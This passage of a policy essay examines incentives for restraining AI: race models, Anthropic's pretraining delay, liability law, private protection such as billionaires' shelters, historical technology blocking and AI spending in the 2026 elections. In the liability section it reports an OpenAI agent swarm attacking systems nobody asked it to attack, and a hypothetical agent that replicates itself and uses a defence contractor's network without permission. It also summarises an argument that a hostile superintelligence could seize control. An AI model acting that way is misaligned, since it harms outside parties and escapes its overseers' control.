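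Decker (2026) makes a similar argument about real companies in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He thinks a company can reduce the risk by monitoring its models more closely during training or delaying when something looks dangerous. These steps cost money, so he argues that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. He expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would then take more risks.

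The model probably overstates the benefits of mergers, because a team in it only gives up its place in the race when it invests in safety. A lone developer in the model would therefore take every precaution, but a real monopolist would still have to spend money on safety and delay its profits. In the founder's case, removing all his rivals would raise the cost he counts from $1.8 million to $18 million, while the full cost to Americans would be $34 trillion. He could no longer say that someone else would do it, but he would still be ignoring nearly all the harm. He would also have power that no competitor could check.

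A merger between two American companies would not make either less hostile to China. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Those measures could help without leaving one developer in charge.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is a useful test of these arguments because its leaders speak openly about catastrophe. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause even if rivals did not. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

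Less than two weeks after that statement, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

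This is more than a purely selfish developer would do. But Anthropic has mostly taken the easier steps alone and asked for the harder ones to apply to every company. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He wrote that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies and help from governments. In November he proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, as an experiment.

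In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that acceleration together.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Both could be true, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company could lose much of its lead while dangerous AI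 arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

The 14-day wait may do more. If a developer kept using it as AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither of these waits would add nearly that much time.

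Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

#### The case for continuing

Amodei's defence is that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. He argues that if Anthropic shows that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, other companies will copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

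A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, put numbers on a related argument in a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, then dropping out would make a good outcome less likely. Applied to the founder's example, the argument is that the rivals' risk is higher than 1 percent, so going ahead makes everyone safer.

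The writer Scott Alexander has made the fullest case against "SURA", his name for the view that developers should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position as being that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the world also needs careful companies at the front if the race goes on. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's later clarification that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

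#### The case for stopping

The problem with RogerDearnaley's calculation is that any developer can make it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compared Alexander's position with a far cruder call for America to dominate AI. He found the same reasoning in both: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. If several companies each believe this, each will see a rival's victory as a near-disaster. In the race model, this is high enmity, which leads every team to take fewer precautions.

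Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the benefits of Anthropic's Race to the Top outweigh its harms. He argues that Anthropic's effort to build superintelligence pushes others to compete harder, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

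Other critics accept that Anthropic faces a hard choice but think it owes the world more. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was unsure whether it can be right to build such a technology because others would do it worse, but he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the situation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) went further, arguing that a developer on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He calculated that if six more generations of models lay between full self-improvement and losing control, 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days.

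Most of this argument concerns stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a pause that ends if other companies don't join, with staff working on alignment and products in the meantime. If there is a one-in-five chance that all the founder's rivals would follow, a trial pause removes an expected 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as quitting alone, and he loses only some of his lead. Irving concedes that companies may find this hard to agree to, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really pausing.

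Anthropic's delay could have served as a trial of this kind, but Amodei did not make its length depend on whether rivals joined. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators should be able to find out, and a conditional pause would be much easier to trust if every company had such evaluators.

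### Making developers pay for the harm

A company that had to compensate everyone it harmed would bear their losses as its own costs. Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution would reduce expected damages by $2.5 million, so a company liable for them should take it.

A company with only $20 million in assets would save just $1 million, because it can't pay more than it has, so it would do better financially to skip the precaution. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Even giant companies could be judgment-proof after a large enough AI disaster. In his September essay, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.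 Shareholders normally lose no more than their investment, whatever the company owes, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wanted courts to charge developers for uninsurable risks, which are too large for any company or insurer to cover, before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been far worse, the developer would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. The OpenAI incident is the sort of case he had in mind. Weil also favoured strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that followed the best available methods might owe nothing, even if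 those methods left a serious danger.

Punitive damages for smaller accidents might discourage remote risks of extinction, but they could not make a developer bear the full cost of the risks that many AI researchers fear. In a rough calculation that values each life at $10 million, the deaths of all Americans would cost about $3,400 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. If the same system had a 10 percent chance of first causing a smaller accident, a court could recover that cost by adding $34 billion to the damages for the accident, which a few AI companies could pay. A 1 percent chance of extinction has an expected cost of $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. No company could pay that, even if a smaller accident were certain to come first.

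Even the affordable award would face legal obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For an accident that did $100 million of damage, $34 billion would be 340 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate how likely the accident had been to become a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates.

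Amodei supports a more limited kind of liability, which would exclude Weil's strict liability. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI companies should pay in proportion to their fault when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from being sued. Amodei also says liability is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees, calling it a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own".

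These rules can work only if a court knows whose AI did the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits agents built on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision. The paper proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of corporation with identifiable human owners and its own assets. Victims could trace the harm to the owners, and the agents running the corporation would have reason to avoid lawsuits, which would take resources they need for their goals. This would help with ordinary harms, but a court still could not collect more than the corporation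 and its owners had.

At the end of November 2026, ordinary tort law still applied to American AI companies, and Congress was debating what a federal AI law should contain and how far it should override state laws. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a broader EU directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, although they generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

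## Which AI harms money can keep away

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to other people. But someone who can buy private protection from a danger has less reason to want it removed, even though other people still face it. This weakens premise 4, that the restriction wealthy actors choose will also protect everyone else. It also weakens premise 1, because a rich person who can buy protection may have less to lose than he seems to.

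### What a private shield does to the motive for restraint

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, while *self-insurance* makes it smaller if it happens. A bank can protect itself by hiring a security team to keep attackers out, and self-insure by keeping offline copies of its records in case they get in.

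Suppose an investor thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack will cost him $100 million. His expected loss is $2 million, so a restriction on AI that prevented the attack would be worth $2 million to him. If he could buy a shield for $0.3 million that removed 90 percent of the loss, the restriction would be worth only $0.5 million, because it would save him the price of the shield and the remaining $0.2 million of expected loss. If no shield works, the restriction is still worth $2 million. These figures are the same whether the shield cuts the size of the loss or its probability by 90 percent.

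If the restriction would also cost him $1 million in profits from AI shares, he should support it if he has no shield and oppose it otherwise.

Most people could not make the same choice. The shield saves 1.8 percent of what its owner has at stake, so at $0.3 million it is worth buying only for someone with more than about $17 million to lose.

| Amount at stake | Worth buying the shield? | Value of a restriction to this person | Value as a share of the amount at stake |
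|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | No | $2,000 | 2% |
| $10 million | No | $200,000 | 2% |
| $100 million | Yes | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | Yes | $2.3 million | 0.23% |

The billionaire has 100 times as much at stake as the person with $10 million, but the restriction is worth less than 12 times as much to him. A larger fortune probably needs a more expensive shield, which would bring the two ratios closer together. The billionaire also has no financial reason to care if the attackers turn to people without a shield.

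Ordinary insurance doesn't necessarily have this effect. If an insurer charged the investor a fair premium of $2 million to cover the whole loss, a restriction would still be worth $2 million to him because it would save him the premium. Courbage (2001) notes in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* that, in Ehrlich and Becker's theory, insurance is a substitute for measures that make a loss smaller but can complement measures that make it less likely. The complementary relationship depends on the insurer charging less when the danger falls.

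The sociologist Andrew Szasz calls it an "inverted quarantine" when people withdraw from a danger instead of dealing with it. *Shop Till You Drop?*, a review in The New Atlantis of his book *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, explains that the quarantine is inverted because healthy people isolate themselves instead of isolating the sick. Szasz's evidence includes America's Cold War panic over nuclear fallout, when families built shelters in their gardens. He found this ominous, and the investor's calculations give one reason to agree with him.

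### Dangers that reach the rich as well

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) thought it was getting harder for individuals to protect themselves from danger. He accepted that wealthy people could often buy safety, for example by living far from factories, and that poor people still faced more than their share of unemployment and work with toxic materials. But modern industry also produced dangers that spread through air, water and food, which he summed up as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". People might avoid contaminated meat by shopping carefully, but rich and poor households drew their water from the same pipe.

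Beck also described a "boomerang effect", in which a danger eventually harms the people who profit from it. His example was intensive farming, which damages the soil it depends on. It may harm an owner's property even when his health is safe, as when a forest dies or land near a planned power station loses value.

If AI's dangers threaten rich and poor alike, the rich have a selfish reason to reduce them for everyone. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* disputes Beck's view that modern dangers work this way, and Beck himself wrote that some people are more affected than others. Whether money can keep a particular AI harm away depends largely on whether the harm spreads through things the rich share with everyone else.

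Money cannot shield anyone from human extinction. Cook and Graham observed that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that the market values properly, but some things are unique and have no perfect substitute for sale. A person's life is the obvious example. An insurance payment would be useless after an extinction, so insurance does not weaken the motive for restraint.

Money can partly protect people from an engineered pandemic. A rich household can leave the city, filter its air and employ its own doctor, and it can probably get a new treatment sooner than others. But money cannot buy a vaccine that nobody has developed, and the household's staff can bring the disease in. Beck's point about property also applies. An investor who stays healthy will still lose money if the workers and customers of his companies are dying.

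Money can do a lot to stop cyberattacks on a company's own systems, but much less to protect what lies outside them. Aleksandr Antipov (2026), in *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been rehearsing for a major AI incident. Their scenarios include attacks that paralyse the banks, cut off the internet or disrupt power stations and water supplies. A billionaire with his own well and solar panels could keep his house running through such an attack, but his fortune would still depend on the banks. The companies are also discussing how to respond if people demand that they stop developing their most powerful models. This is prudent, but it could become a way for them to avoid restraint.

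Wealth protects people best against lost income, because the wealthy live mostly on what they own. The evidence on how many jobs AI has destroyed so far is mixed. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, the owners of companies that save on wages may end up richer, so lost income gives them little selfish reason to restrict AI.

It is harder to judge how well money protects against repression. A rich person can hire lawyers, move money abroad and obtain a second passport before a government starts using AI to watch and punish its opponents. But a government that controls the courts and banks can seize a fortune, and famous people find it hard to hide. Many rich people might be safest staying friendly with the rulers, which would give them a reason to help with the repression rather than prevent it.

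### Billionaires' shelters

Some wealthy people have already prepared for disaster, though much of the reporting is old and fear of AI is seldom the stated reason. The best-documented project belongs to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) cites a 2023 *Wired* report that his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would include an underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet. Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker. According to Antipov, the estate now covers more than 930 hectares, has its own water and energy supplies, and will have room for over 100 people. Estimates put its total cost above $300 million, presumably mostly for the mansions and land.

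Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. Antipov reports that in October 2026 Altman confirmed that his ranch can run without outside utilities, but denied owning a bunker with weapons on the walls. He attributed his preparations partly to his experience of Covid-19. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and bought property there. In 2022 the authorities there refused him permission to build a lodge partly into a hillside. He bought a mansion in Buenos Aires in 2026. Antipov found no evidence that Elon Musk built his Texas company town, Starbase, as a refuge.

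The largest project is Wamani, a 32,000-hectare property in the Argentine Andes that the entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky and five other investors bought in December 2023. Diario Junio's *El refugio* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* article from August, describes houses, domes and an airstrip, and says the group is preparing for world war or global collapse. Valdez (2026), in *Argentina*, quotes Varsavsky as saying the third world war has already begun.

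Nobody seems to have counted how many rich people own such places. *The Bunker Class* (Stacy, 2026) repeats a guess by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who told *The New Yorker* in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". Hoffman compared buying it to buying a holiday home. A house can serve both purposes, so owning one is weak evidence that someone expects a catastrophe, and even weaker evidence that they have stopped caring about preventing one. Altman, for example, keeps the ranch but has also publicly warned of human extinction.

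The clearest link to AI is a remark that the journalist Karen Hao attributes to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Dupré quotes it from Hao's book: "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

Such a bunker might be little use against the AI it was built to protect against. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called A. Nobody argues that shelters suit disasters that end, such as asteroid impacts and pandemics, because their owners can wait them out. If a hostile superintelligence took over the world, they could never safely come out. Shelters also need spare parts, fuel and skilled staff, which come from an economy that would no longer serve their owners. A. Nobody further argues that the AI would hunt down the last survivors, because even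 one person would pose some risk to it.

The last step is less convincing than the others. People don't spend unlimited effort removing tiny risks, and an AI with other aims might not either. But a shelter that works only while the AI ignores it is very poor protection, and an indifferent AI could still make the surrounding land uninhabitable. Shelters would be more useful if AI set off a war or a temporary collapse of public services.

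An owner's beliefs about his shelter may affect politics more than the protection it actually provides. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the investor's 2 percent risk comes from a disaster that no shelter can survive. A restriction is then worth $1.4 million to him. If he wrongly thinks his shelter protects against everything, he will value the restriction at only $0.5 million. This false sense of safety would make him oppose some restrictions that are in his own interest.

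### Insurance that households cannot buy

People without a fortune can try to protect themselves against lost income by buying shares in AI companies, which should rise if AI takes their jobs. *Hedging the Singularity* (Andrew Chen, 2026) examines how far this can work. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated nearly all of the July 2026 version from his outline of about a page and a half. He designed 25 tests for the agents, chose the best of five drafts, corrected a handful of errors by hand and wrote the preface himself.

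The model contains a typical household and a group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity that displaces the household's income from work. In the baseline case, total consumption rises by 50 percent but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. If it starts with 70 of every 100 units of consumption, it ends with 52.5, while the AI owners go from 30 to 97.5.

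Shares in publicly traded AI companies offer some protection. In the baseline, these companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20 percent. Households will pay extra for shares that do this well when their other income collapses.

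The premium on AI shares rises with the yearly chance of a singularity. If that chance is 0.1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 10.4 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. At 1 percent, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, so AI shares cost about 2.0 times as much per dollar of dividends. That ratio falls to 1.7 if one singularity in five kills everyone, because investors who die get no benefit from their shares.

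Actual stock prices fit this pattern only loosely. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but according to the paper, faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. Investors may also simply expect AI companies to make a lot of money.

Public shares can't fully insure the household, because much of the gain goes to stakes it can't buy. Founders and early investors hold some of these stakes. OpenAI's stock-market listing, for example, was still delayed in October 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. Other stakes will be in companies that don't exist yet. Households also can't all protect themselves by buying more public shares at once, because every buyer needs a seller, and the extra demand mainly pushes up the price.

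### Why people who own no AI may want to block it

According to Chen's Proposition 3, sufficiently cautious households may block AI even when it would make society richer overall. In this part of the model, a singularity can either raise or cut the household's share of consumption, and an increase is more likely. The household can stop AI development by permanently giving up a small part of its consumption.

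In the paper's numerical example, the singularity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a 70 percent chance of being good if it does not kill everyone. The good outcome raises the household's consumption from 70 to 150, and the bad one lowers it to 52.5. The household would gain more than 70 percent on average, but it still chooses to give up 1 percent of its consumption forever to block AI. If it could buy founders' stakes, it would be sure of a 50 percent gain and would let AI go ahead.

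The household refuses such a good average outcome because Chen sets γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 10. At that level, losing a quarter of one's consumption lowers welfare about 12 times as much as unlimited wealth would raise it. A γ of 10 is extreme. Chen uses 4 to calculate the share prices, and Jones thought 2 or 3 looked sensible.

With extinction left out, the equations behind the example imply that the household blocks AI only if γ is about 9 or higher. At a γ of 4, it would not block AI even if doing so were free. Blocking is more plausible when the household could lose more. Chen also considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's. If the bad outcome were that severe and still had a 30 percent chance, a γ of 3 would be enough for the household to block AI.

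Chen admits in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. The model gives every level of consumption a negative utility and extinction a utility of zero, so the household would prefer extinction to staying alive. Jones's formula avoids this problem with its constant ū. Proposition 3 is therefore an argument about lost income, and it can't be used to decide how a household should weigh lost income against extinction.

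Within those limits, the paper identifies a source of support for restriction that the suspicious version of the argument leaves out. The household owns no private AI stakes and wouldn't gain exclusive access to anything. It wants restraint because it can't insure itself, whereas an AI owner doesn't need that insurance. Other wealthy people could be in the same position if their fortunes depend on businesses that AI would displace. The paper suggests that households with larger shares of consumption have more reason to block AI, but this partly reflects a cap in the model, since a household that already receives 70 percent of all consumption can't double its share.

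#### The case for transfers

If households want to block AI because they can't buy insurance, a government could insure them by taxing AI owners after a singularity and giving the money to everyone else. Chen assumes that such transfers waste some of the money, with a larger fraction wasted at higher tax rates. In his main case, a 20 percent tax would lose a tenth of its revenue.

That tax would just restore the household's old standard of living in the baseline case. The AI owners consume 97.5 units after the singularity, so the tax raises 19.5, of which about 17.5 reach the household, raising its consumption from 52.5 back to 70. The household would then lose nothing in the bad outcome, so in the model it would have no reason to block AI. It would also need AI shares less, so their price would fall.

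Transfers help more when AI produces more growth. If total consumption grows tenfold and the household's halves, a 30 percent tax would leave the household with about three and a half times what it had before, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted. Chen therefore suggests designing, in advance, transfers that start only if a singularity happens.

The model assumes the government can collect the tax, but AI owners would be far richer by then and might move their wealth abroad or use it to change the law. Households would have to trust a promise that becomes harder to enforce just when they need it, so they might reasonably ask for a stake in AI companies beforehand.

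Transfers would also give households less reason to want AI restrained, much as the shield did for the investor. Jones's formula implies that people should accept a higher risk of extinction once they share in AI's profits. A government that protected everyone's income would remove a good reason to fear AI without making extinction less likely.

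## When powerful groups block a technology, and what they have sought for AI

A household that can't insure itself against AI has a reason to block it, but households rarely decide which technologies a country allows. Rulers sometimes do, and in the nineteenth century several kept out railways and factories that would have made them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that these rulers feared losing power. Their theory helps identify who might try to stop AI, and the people who own it are not the most likely candidates.

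### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

Acemoglu and Robinson think a powerful group has more reason to fear a technology that might remove it from power. They consider the common explanation for blocking, that people whose businesses would suffer lobby against the technology, incomplete. A group strong enough to block a technology could instead allow it and tax the winners if it expected to stay in power, and a ruler collects more tax from a richer country. A group that might lose power can't count on sharing in those gains, because nobody can credibly promise to go on compensating a ruler who has lost office.

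In each round of their model, the ruler first decides whether to adopt a technology that costs nothing and would multiply output by α. Citizens then learn what replacing him would cost them and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because he already has power and wants more output to tax.

Refusing a new technology makes a ruler less popular. Citizens will replace a ruler who refused it if they would lose less by replacing him than they would gain from the technology. They will replace one who adopted it only if they would be better off without him anyway. But adopting it can also make him easier to remove. Industry may enrich merchants who then compete for power, or stir up unrest in places where he has few soldiers. His skill at governing the old economy may also not carry over to the new one.

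The cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output, is random. On average it is µ if he has adopted the technology and γµ if he hasn't, where γ is at least 1. So µ measures his advantage over challengers, and γ measures how much of that advantage the technology would destroy. His chance of keeping power is

½ + µ if he adopts, and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he refuses,

where any result above 1 means certainty. Adopting also multiplies his future income by α, so he refuses only if α times the first chance is smaller than the second.

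Suppose the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and γ is 3. The formulas then give these results for three rulers:

| Ruler's advantage over challengers (µ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 40% | Adopts |
| Moderate (0.2) | 70% | 100% | Refuses |
| Large (0.5) | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

The weak ruler adopts the technology because he is in danger either way, and refusing would make it worse. The strong ruler adopts it for the extra income because he can't lose office. Only the ruler in between blocks it, since 10 percent more income isn't worth a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Even he would adopt it if it raised output by about 24 percent or more.

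In two extensions of the model, Acemoglu and Robinson find that a ruler is more likely to block a technology if he has a large income that it would not increase, such as rent from land worked by serfs, because he would have more to lose if he lost office. He is less likely to block it if a more advanced country might invade, because he could also lose his throne by falling behind.

### Railways and revolution

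Russia built only one railway line under Tsar Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. His government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways and freed the serfs. Industry then brought unrest to the cities, as Nicholas's government had feared, and a revolution in 1905.

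In Austria-Hungary, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The empire got its first steam line only after he died in 1835, and the government did not promote industry vigorously until after the revolution of 1848. In both empires the aristocracy drew large incomes from feudal estates, which a new regime could easily have seized.

British landowners had less to fear from industry because the House of Lords protected their interests, they extended the vote gradually over half a century, and many of them also had money in trade. They let industry grow even though it lowered the value of their land. In Germany, the Prussian landowners known as Junkers at first opposed factories in the east because they expected factories to spread socialism. Their attitude changed after 1850, as they formed an alliance with industrialists that kept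 them in power. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade to keep the country stable until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan then industrialised quickly, while its rulers concentrated power in the central government and left much of industry to a few families close to it.

By 1913, industrial output per head was 115 in Britain, 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in both Russia and Japan, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Russia and Japan had both started from 7 or 8 in 1860, and both governments had changed course under foreign pressure at about the same time, so their equal figures need not count against a theory that contrasts the two countries.

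Acemoglu and Robinson call these readings "necessarily speculative" and say that firmer conclusions would require statistical tests. A particular weakness is that nobody can measure how secure a ruler felt. The Junkers count as insecure before 1850 and secure afterwards, but a historian who already knows when they stopped resisting industry can easily choose labels that fit the theory. The evidence that rulers feared revolution is stronger, because some of them said they did.

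### Who would be in the tsar's position

These cases support premise 3, that powerful people can stop a technology, at least for a few decades, but not premise 4, that the restriction will protect everyone else. The tsar and the emperor were protecting themselves, and their subjects stayed poorer as a result. The technology in the model isn't dangerous, so blocking it always makes society worse off.

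AI owners are more like the factory owners in this history than like the tsar. AI makes them richer and more influential, so they don't have the tsar's reason to block it. They might still restrict it out of fear for their lives, but we have no evidence about that motive from the nineteenth century.

It is harder to predict whether heads of government would block AI. If AI helps a government to watch its opponents, it may strengthen the ruler's position. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that would mean a γ below 1, a case they exclude, in which the ruler would always adopt the technology. Foreign rivalry also favours adoption. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump described AI as a contest with China with no "second place", and promised never to stifle AI. A ruler worried about invasion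 reasons in much the same way.

Elected politicians also have to please voters. In the model, citizens always gain from technology, so political competition makes rulers adopt it. If voters expect AI to eliminate their jobs or raise their electricity bills, competition could instead make politicians block it.

The remaining candidates are people with influence that they would lose to AI. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, thinks the most dangerous of them are people with advanced degrees. He contrasts them with horses, whose numbers in America fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 after engines took over their work. This caused no political trouble because horses have no power. Male workers without degrees had some power, but not enough to protect their wages. Educated professionals have skills and connections that help them organise, and Turchin argues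 that surpluses of educated young people drove revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring.

Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of law graduates' reported starting salaries are near $190,000, about half are near $60,000, and almost none are in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, which would leave many more graduates with debts and no route into the elite. He expects some of them would become a "counter-elite" that leads popular anger against the government.

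Turchin's examples of lawyers who led revolutions include Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, but a list of famous cases doesn't show how often unemployed lawyers rebel. He also agreed with a reader that the number of young Americans in the most rebellious age group is now falling. And a counter-elite might prefer to take control of AI, or tax its owners, rather than stop it. Turchin's argument is more convincing for expecting organised opposition to AI companies than for predicting what the opposition would demand.

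### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI owners paid for campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate. They gave mainly to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. NOTUS also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity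 as donors.

Outsiders can't trace all of this money. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, lists an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

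The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of what one of the network's super PACs raised in the spring. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million himself, and that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it goes to elections. Even with that condition, the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

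#### One primary in New York

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates AI, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) reports $19 million in spending for him, which includes money from other groups that campaign for AI safety.

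Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, Bores, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. Leading the Future punished the author of a state AI law, as it had set out to do, but the winner also supported regulation.

#### The general election

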